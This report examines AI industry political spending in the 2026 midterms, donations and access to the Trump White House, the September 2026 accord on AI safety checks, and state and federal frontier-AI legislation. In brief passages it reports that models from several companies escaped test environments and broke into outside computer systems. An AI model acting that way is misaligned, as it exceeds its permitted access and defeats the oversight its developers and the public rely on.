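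By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. Every candidate whom Public First supported had won except Bores. Some of these candidates would have won without help, so it is as hard to tell how much the spending mattered as it is with Fairshake's record.

### The general election

After New York, the networks became more cautious. Sledge compared their spending with independent race ratings and found that only 5% had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, and its network still had $34 million in hand.

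Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres. That is plausible, but the Fairshake model also normally includes spending on safe seats. The unspent $34 million is better evidence of a retreat, unless the network was saving it for later.

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham. Graham, a Republican, had filled the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. She spoke in favour of building data centres when many Republicans were avoiding the subject. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. Graham's opponents also used the spending against her. *These are the candidates attracting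 the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reported on a hostile ad describing data centres as "bankrolling her campaign". Andrews won in a state that Republicans normally carry easily.

Democrats took the House and the Senate that night. Most Republicans supported by either AI network in close races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. But the Republicans Public First supported also lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI.

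Headlines about the industry's defeat also combined AI with crypto. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning, and had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in those races. By White's later count, crypto committees alone spent $69.5 million on losing efforts in the general election, so only a small part of the loss belonged to AI donors, who had avoided most of the races they could have lost.

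### Checking the totals

Published totals for AI election money range from $79 million to $250 million because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs for or against candidates for 68 House and Senate seats | State races, nonprofits' issue ads, running costs and unspent money |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies and individuals to super PACs and nonprofits, on both sides | How much the recipients spent, and on what |
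| Over $200 million | What the two main networks claimed to have raised by the end of June, including through nonprofits | Meta's committees and other separate groups |
| $250 million | The $79 million above, plus $170.5 million that crypto super PACs spent on federal races | The same items as the first row |

The $79 million and $250 million figures are the easiest to check, because White's tracker takes them from super PACs' FEC reports. The Campaign Legal Center's figure of over $180 million includes gifts to nonprofits, so FEC filings alone are not enough to reproduce it.

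Leading the Future and Public First have both claimed to have raised far more than their super PACs have reported. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced raising more than $140 million. Three months later, its super PACs' filings showed $75.8 million. The gap is wider for Public First, which claimed $80 million in June, when its super PACs had reported raising only $9.2 million. They had already spent more than twice that amount. This mismatch probably arises because committees must report large ad purchases within a day or two but can report donations later.

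This does not show that the networks exaggerated. According to NOTUS, a nonprofit that praises or criticises a candidate's record on AI need only report its total income once a year to the tax authorities, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for". Leading the Future's super PAC held $39.3 million of the $70 million that the pro-industry operation had at the end of 2025, and the only public source for the rest is the network itself.

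Even money that passes through a super PAC can be hard to trace. The Intercept found that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Delaware does not require companies to publish their owners' names. If a committee pays a company that then pays others, the committee's filings can show the first payment but not the final recipients. A watchdog alleges that the practice breaks FEC disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions.

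The federal totals also do not include some state spending. WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida.

### Three readings of the result

Sam Altman said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This was an unusual admission, because the president of his company is one of the main donors, although Altman also had reason to distance OpenAI from an unpopular campaign. The South Carolina loss supports his view, and so does the content of the networks' ads. Curi (2026) found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the ads largely avoided AI in nearly 50 races. The donors evidently doubted that their position on AI would attract votes, and a member who wins on other issues has no obligation to voters on AI policy.

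Altman's verdict that the money failed fits the general election better than the primaries, where nearly all of Leading the Future's candidates won. Showing that it failed in the primaries too would require evidence that the members it helped vote on AI bills much like colleagues from the same party and similar districts who received no help. But because the network chose people who already agreed with it, comparing each member's votes with what he or she had said about AI before receiving help would be more useful.

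#### Deterrence

The money may instead have influenced politicians it never targeted. A person quoted in Wilkins's *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* predicted that candidates would often find it "easier to say nothing" about AI. If so, some bills would never be introduced, and this effect would not be visible in election results. Public First may have benefited from the opposite effect. Transformer argued that the false belief that Anthropic was paying for Public First's campaigns could have given politicians the confidence to support stronger rules.

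Crypto provides a partial test. Fairshake had defeated Brown and held a huge reserve, but *Issue 110* (White, 2026) reported that the industry's main bill, the Clarity Act, fell far short of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate. The vote came about a month before the midterms, when senators had good reason to take Fairshake's threats seriously. Many defied it anyway, and fear of the super PAC was not enough to pass a complicated law against determined opposition.

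A donor who wants to block new AI rules only needs to make some legislators hesitate, while a donor who wants Congress to override state AI laws usually needs the support of 60 senators. The threat of election spending could therefore protect AI companies from new federal limits without producing the national framework that Leading the Future wants.

Legislators' behaviour could show whether fear of super PAC spending weakened their support for AI rules. If it did, members who favoured strict rules before August 2025 and could lose a primary would have become quieter than members with the same views and safe seats. They would have dropped their support for bills, accepted weaker drafts or avoided recorded votes. Retiring members are a good comparison because a super PAC cannot threaten their re-election. If they support limits on AI developers more often than colleagues with similar records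 who are running again, fear of donors becomes a more likely explanation. That gap should also narrow after November 2026 if super PACs' election defeats made the threat less believable.

#### Backlash

Bores believes the campaign against him helped his cause. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers credited to anger at the industry's attacks. The organisers had an interest in saying so, but the money came in just after Bores lost, which fits their account. By the autumn, other groups were running ads that attacked candidates over AI directly.

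It is harder to show that the donations changed voters' minds. According to Stan, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but many people had reasons to dislike them that were unrelated to super PACs, such as higher electricity bills. Graham might have lost even without the industry's $4.8 million, since she had defended data centres and her party was losing across the country.

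Anger about data centres also does not necessarily lead to restraint on frontier AI. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who had once welcomed data centres to the state, responded to the anger by sponsoring a bill to keep consumers from paying for the centres' grid upgrades. A legislator can support such a bill and still oppose any limit on the AI systems that companies build.

The backlash would count as a policy failure for the donors only if later votes favoured binding rules on AI developers, such as mandatory testing or a power to block a release. Support for such rules should grow most among members whose races featured attacks on AI money, and members the industry helped should try to prove their independence. A general move towards regulation in the new Congress would not be enough, because Democrats won control for many reasons and were already more sceptical of the industry on data centres,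 so the comparison has to be between members of the same party.

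## Gifts to the President and access to the White House

A president can change much of federal AI policy by signing an order, so a donor who wants the White House to act has to persuade one person and a few advisers rather than 60 senators. Money given to Donald Trump's causes since November 2024 can still please him even though he cannot run for president again, and MAGA Inc., the main super PAC that supports him, can spend what it receives on other Republicans.

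### The gifts

Elon Musk gave the most by far. FEC filings show that he spent about $290 million to elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, mostly through his own super PAC, America PAC.

After the election, technology companies that had not campaigned for Trump gave to his inaugural committee. The committee reported raising $239 million, more than twice what Trump's first inauguration raised in 2017. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia gave $1 million each, as did Sam Altman personally. These sums are trivial for such donors and look more like an attempt to start on good terms with a new president than payment for a particular policy.

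The gifts to MAGA Inc. were larger. Freddy Brewster of The Lever, an investigative news site, traced several of them through FEC records, and Raw Story summarised the findings in *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026). The four gifts Raw Story lists total $44 million, more than half of it from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna.

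Trump has also raised private money for a new White House ballroom. In October 2025 the White House published a list of donors that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, but not how much each had given. One sum is public because of a lawsuit, in which Google's YouTube agreed to pay $22 million towards the ballroom to settle Trump's claim over the suspension of his account.

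| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Elon Musk | America PAC and other Republican groups | About $290 million | FEC filings |
| Winter 2024–25 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Sam Altman | Inaugural committee | $1 million each | The committee's FEC report |
| January 2025 | Tools for Humanity, a company linked to Altman | MAGA Inc. | $5 million | FEC filing cited by The Lever |
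| March 2025 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | MAGA Inc. | $9 million together | FEC records cited by The Lever |
| June 2025 | Elon Musk | MAGA Inc. | $5 million | FEC records cited by The Lever |
| September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million together | FEC records cited by The Lever |
| September 2025 | YouTube (Google) | White House ballroom | $22 million | Legal settlement |
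| By October 2025 | Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Palantir | White House ballroom | Not published | White House donor list |

Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, also reportedly gave $45 million to a nonprofit, but this figure is harder to check than those in the table.

### Advisers with stakes in AI

Some investors gained influence by joining the government. In December 2024 Trump chose David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a post usually called "AI and crypto czar". Sacks had hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco that June. He served as a part-time "special government employee", which let him keep his position at Craft.

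Federal law forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances. A superior can waive the ban in writing after judging that the official's stake is too small to be likely to compromise their work. The White House gave Sacks two such waivers in 2025, one for crypto and one for AI, on the basis that he had sold or was selling most of the holdings that could cause a conflict.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, including 449 in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. The waivers did not disclose the value of his remaining stakes, and the number of companies is a poor substitute because hundreds of small holdings in start-ups may be worth less than one large holding in Nvidia. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors officials' ties to business, argued in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*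 (2026) that Sacks had steered AI policy to benefit the industry.

Sacks called the Times report a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules, and that government service had cost him money because he had to sell assets. His defenders can add that nearly every technology company now uses AI, so anyone who has invested successfully in the field will have stakes like his. If the government excluded all such people, it would lose much of the available expertise. That potential loss is a good reason to ask investors for advice, but a weaker reason to put one in charge of policy.

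Sacks's opinions were also common in the administration. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes a February 2025 speech in Paris in which Vice President JD Vance warned that heavy regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He suggested that AI companies asking for rules might be trying to crush future competitors. Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". Trump would probably have appointed someone with similar views even if Sacks had owned no shares.

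Sacks's departure is a rough test of his influence. He gave up the post in late March 2026, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, took over the work. The administration then began to consider safety evaluations and reports on risky models, measures Trump had largely scrapped the year before. But Tech Brew's *Trump's AI reversal* attributes the change mainly to two powerful new models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the dangers they posed to computer security. Because the new models and the new advisers arrived at about the same time, it is hard to say which caused the change.

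Other executives advise the President through his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In March 2026 Trump appointed Andreessen, Ellison, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, with Sacks as a co-chair. The council cannot issue or block rules. It gives its members a formal channel to the President, though most could probably reach him without it.

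### The reporting rule that the Commerce Department withdrew

On September 11, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring AI developers to report regularly on their most advanced models. The Trump administration formally withdrew the proposal in December 2025. Brewster describes the sequence as money coming in, followed by the removal of regulations.

The text in the Federal Register (2024) describes how the rule would have worked. It covered anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or planned to within six months, and anyone who acquired a computing cluster above a set size. They had to notify the department every quarter. Officials would then send questions, and the company had 30 days to answer. The questions would cover:

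- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they guarded them
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, such as helping to build a biological weapon
- anything else that bore on safety or national security.

The department would have kept the answers confidential. It had collected similar information once, through a compulsory survey in January 2024, and the rule would have made that collection routine.

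The rule required disclosure, the mildest form of restraint. Officials estimated that it would apply to at most 15 companies, all of them rich, and take 5,000 hours of work a year, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees for the whole industry. It is hard to believe that the Brockmans gave $25 million to avoid this paperwork. Donors might have feared stricter rules later, since a government that receives regular reports of dangerous test results is better placed to impose them. They might equally have had other goals, such as cheaper electricity for data centres or fewer state laws.

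Brewster quotes officials who said they needed the rule to prevent "dangerous accidents" that could kill people. In the proposal, that passage is about military products built on AI models. The department justified the whole rule on national defence grounds because its legal power came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industry. But the proposal also mentioned weapons, hacking and models that could copy themselves, so The Lever is right that it had a safety purpose.

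#### The rival explanation

The rule also depended on Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect these reports and defined which models they should cover. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his new policy. On this account, the rule could not have survived after January, and its withdrawal eleven months later was a formality.

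The dates support this explanation. Of the four gifts to MAGA Inc. in The Lever's timeline, only the $5 million that Tools for Humanity gave at some point in January could have come before the repeal. The other three gifts, totalling $39 million, came after it.

Trump had also promised to cancel the order as early as December 2023, at a rally in Iowa about five weeks after Biden signed it, and the Republicans put the pledge in their 2024 platform. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that the move had been expected for months. According to Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025), Trump revoked nearly 80 of Biden's executive actions at once. Most had nothing to do with AI donors, so a general wish to undo Biden's work is enough to explain why the AI order was among them.

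But the repeal did not legally require the Commerce Department to drop the rule. The Defense Production Act was still in force, and the department's authority to run such surveys came from an order that Barack Obama had signed in 2012. Trump's officials could have rewritten the proposal on that basis but chose not to, and donors could have influenced that choice at any time in 2025.

Money that arrived in March, June and September cannot have caused a repeal in January unless the donors had promised it beforehand, and nobody has produced evidence of such a promise. The gifts could still have helped to keep the rule from coming back, but their timing is weak evidence of that, because a president who receives large gifts all year will have received one shortly before almost anything he does.

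Better evidence would come from inside the Commerce Department. The Lever's account would look much stronger if staff were drafting a final version of the proposal in mid-2025 and stopped after a call from the White House. If they had not worked on it since January, the gifts were probably irrelevant. It would also help to know whether the department withdrew other proposals based on revoked Biden orders at about the same time, including some that no large donor cared about.

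The companies also lobbied. Brewster describes a pressure campaign against federal rules by AI companies that now claim they always welcomed such rules. Lobbying might have influenced officials even if the donations did not, so treating the two as one makes the donations look more influential than the evidence shows.

### The White House accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into outside computer systems, and pressure for regulation grew. In mid-September, Trump dismissed the push for regulation, claiming that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as CBS News reported in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

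On September 29 he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up:

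1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

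The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text is short, and its only statement on later legislation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps". It sets no penalty for a company that ignores it and no limit on how fast companies may develop more capable models. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding".

On paper, the accord goes further than the rule Commerce withdrew, which did not require outside audits or make companies fix problems. The two differ in who learns about problems and what they can do about them.

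| | Commerce Department's proposed rule | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with criminal penalties under the Defense Production Act for wilful refusal | None |
| Who receives test results or audit reports | The Commerce Department | A committee of the company's own board |
| Outside audit | Not required | Yes |
| Duty to fix problems | None | Yes, but only as a voluntary commitment |
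| Who is covered | Any developer above the computing threshold | The six companies that signed |

Trump expected the companies to police each other. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they can only do so if they hear about them, and under the accord each company's audit reports go to its own directors. The regular meetings could help if companies disclosed their failures there, but the accord does not require them to.

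Trump also proposed a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An overseer with access to the audits would be a real change, even without the power to issue fines.

Sacks, by then an outside adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. Supporters could also point out that fierce rivals accepted the same list of checks in one day, while Congress had spent years without passing a law on frontier AI. If Congress does legislate, companies will find it harder to convince lawmakers that outside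 audits are unworkable.

Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents, and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. The accord changes little for companies that, as the Associated Press noted, were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

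Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. This was consistent with Anthropic's position that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. A voluntary agreement with no penalties gives a company little confidence that its rivals will slow down too.

### A policy, a hearing or an ally

Arguments about these gifts often mix up three claims. Donors may have bought a policy that Trump would not otherwise have adopted. They may have bought a chance to make their case to him when other people did not get one. Or they may have backed a politician who already agreed with them.

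The evidence on the 2025 decisions best supports the view that donors backed a candidate who already agreed with them. Trump had promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI before Andreessen, Horowitz or Musk endorsed him. The donations could still have changed policy by helping Trump win, but nobody can show whether Musk's $290 million decided the election.

There is good evidence that some donors wanted a hearing and got one. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes a July 2024 podcast in which Andreessen and Horowitz explained their support for Trump. They had recently had a three-hour dinner with him at his New Jersey golf club. Horowitz complained that they had failed to meet President Biden and had asked at least six times to see Gary Gensler, who then regulated the securities markets. But they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security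 adviser and commerce secretary, which is far more access than most citizens get.

Andreessen said that he and Horowitz had discussed the platform's pledge to repeal Biden's order and "confirmed" it with Trump, who had already been promising the repeal for seven months. The dinner may have made Trump more committed to the repeal, but it cannot have given him the idea. Horowitz recalled Trump telling them that AI was "very scary" but that America had to beat China. These quotations don't fully support the claims of Techdirt's Mike Masnick, who concludes that the two men cared about access rather than policy and asserts that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner.

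People who are not donors also get a hearing. Amodei sat at the same table as Brockman and Musk in September 2026, although his company had financed the other side of the fight over AI rules and Trump's supporters treated him as a villain. He was there because Anthropic builds some of the most capable models and the government wanted its signature. The heads of Google and Nvidia probably also got in because their companies are important, whatever they gave to the inauguration.

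The claim that donors bought a policy has less support. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights made a version of it in *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025), calling Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws an "early return" on the companies' efforts to cultivate him. But the policy the donors had supposedly bought did not last. In June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. That alone proves little, because Anthropic was not on good terms with Trump. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence against the claim. Nine months after OpenAI's president gave MAGA Inc. $25 million, the company also had to limit the initial release of a new model at the government's request.

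Constantin (2026), citing Politico, reported in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives who had supported Trump's deregulation soon complained that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. Some in the industry even missed Biden's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A company knows what it must do under a published rule with a comment period, but if it relies on the President's goodwill, it can lose its protection as soon as he changes his mind.

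The most likely case of donors changing a decision came in May 2026, a few weeks before the crackdown. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that technology billionaires talked Trump out of an AI order he was considering. Much of his own movement favoured regulation, so he was not simply following his voters. The episode still does not show that he changed his mind because of their money, since he valued some of the billionaires' companies and advice for other reasons.

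Their victory was partial and brief. Proposals that month included giving the government 90 days to examine new models before release. The order Trump signed in June allowed up to 30 days and was voluntary on its face, as Conner (2026) explains in *The Many Open Questions*. The shorter period may reflect the industry's objections, but there was also a practical case for it. In May, Lawfare had questioned whether the government's testing centre could handle a 90-day queue, given that companies had recently released six models in three months.

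## The fight over state laws and federal AI legislation

A president can drop an order or an accord at any time, but a law binds companies until legislators repeal it or a court strikes it down. By December 2026, California and New York had passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress had not. AI companies and investors had spent almost three years trying to block such state laws, soften them or get Congress to override them. These fights are a better test of the industry's influence than elections are, because anyone can compare a bill's drafts and see what changed.

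### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and over $100 million to train, a threshold that no known model had reached. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June version of the bill required a developer to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely before training it. Before release, the developer had to check whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass an outside audit.

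Fines could reach 10% of what the model cost to develop, excluding labour, and 30% for repeat violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the maximum fines were about $10 million and $30 million. The committee thought the requirements were "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to do similar checks.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, among them the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and trade associations such as TechNet opposed it. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring, according to KQED. The company urged Governor Gavin Newsom to leave AI regulation to the federal government so that companies would not face a "patchwork" of state laws, Fortune (2024) reported. TechNet wanted California to wait for federal safety standards. The Nation (2024) pointed out that those standards depended on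 Biden's executive order, which Republicans had promised to reverse. Trump revoked the order five months later.

Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it, and he made many of the changes. According to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, the August version dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and exempted researchers who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's open model. Wiener also narrowed the state's power to punish a developer before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain, according to Pluribus News, which quoted the letter. Elon Musk supported the bill with fewer reservations.

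Both houses passed SB 1047 by about three to one. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His main reason was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered (Michigan Public, 2024). He also warned of the burden on California's leading AI companies.

The blog Astral Codex Ten, which relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, found the first reason hard to believe, because hardly anyone on either side had wanted stricter rules for small models. It named the investor Ron Conway, later a backer of Leading the Future, as the most likely influence. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom defeat a recall in 2021, and apparently lobbied for the veto. The blog admitted it did not fully understand why Conway cared, and it had no direct evidence of the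 two men's communications.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a law that also applied only to the largest models, so his objection to that approach cannot have been decisive. Any of several other influences might have been enough, including donors, pressure from companies that employ many Californians, a letter from eight Democratic members of Congress about the state's "innovation economy", and Nancy Pelosi's call for a veto.

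### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of advisers on AI. The first adviser listed was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had criticised SB 1047 and whose start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz. The group's report in June 2025 nevertheless recommended that developers disclose more about safety, and Wiener wrote much of this into a new bill, SB 53.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, describe the risks of each new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn about dangers. Wiener dropped a requirement for outside audits late in the process. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed, while Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by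 following European or federal arrangements.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments reduced the reporting duties and penalties and removed the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, the only provision that could have blocked a release. In return, the state gained a small office within its financial regulator to oversee frontier developers.

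| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act after Hochul's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models costing over $100 million to train | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
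| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic both eventually welcomed the New York law. The companies had failed to prevent regulation in either state, but both laws require only disclosure. One explanation is lobbying. Another is that Hochul wanted to match California so that companies would face the same rules in both states, since the industry had complained about a patchwork of state laws. If so, that complaint led to a weaker law in New York without any action by Congress.

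Companies may be even more successful against bills that attract less attention. In 2024 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also lobbied against a California bill on discrimination by AI systems in housing, finance, insurance and health care. According to KQED, a Senate committee narrowed the bill to employment, and its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it before it reached the governor.

### Three attempts at preemption

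The simplest way for the industry to escape state laws is for Congress to forbid them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting national rules in their place. Republican leaders put the ban there because the Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

OpenAI had asked the White House that March to relieve companies of state AI laws, and other large technology companies lobbied for the ban. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the *New York Times*. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year ban as a compromise and then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the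 ban.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, because many of the 99 senators had been prepared to accept the compromise a day earlier and voted to remove the ban only once it was certain to lose. But the vote showed that the industry could not keep even a bare majority for preemption with nothing in return. House Republicans tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn and gave up in early December.

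Trump then acted alone, with an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list those it considered burdensome, and agencies to make some federal grants depend on states' cooperation. It left aside state laws on child safety and a few other subjects. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested every preemption effort since then, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The group is clearly right about the order, because only a law passed by Congress, or rules made under one, can override a state law. The threat of lawsuits and lost grants could still make states more cautious, but Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

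The third attempt came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws on developing AI models. In exchange, it would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI.

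House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Six months later, nobody had formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

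In one year, supporters went from seeking ten years of preemption with no federal rules to seeking three years with regular audits, and they still could not get it. Leading the Future spent millions on candidates during much of that time. Its money may have kept preemption on the agenda, but did not make it easier to pass.

### The bills pending in December 2026

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of their draft separately as the FRONTIER Act. It set tiered duties based on a developer's size, with outside audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors still presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws. After companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems and staff resigned in protest, the bills became stronger.

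Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have outsiders evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

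| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval for each advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |

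The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause other people. It would also let the government limit how quickly a company increases its models' capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues take to mean that officials could forbid fully automated AI research. Such a limit could serve as a common rule. But apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.

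None of the three bills would override stricter state laws. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for her state's own safeguards.

#### What blocks them

The immediate obstacle is time, because pending bills expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors must then start again. Party leaders had shown little urgency even before the election. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that three Senate bills had no timetable for a vote, including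 Republican John Kennedy's proposal to require an AI "kill switch".

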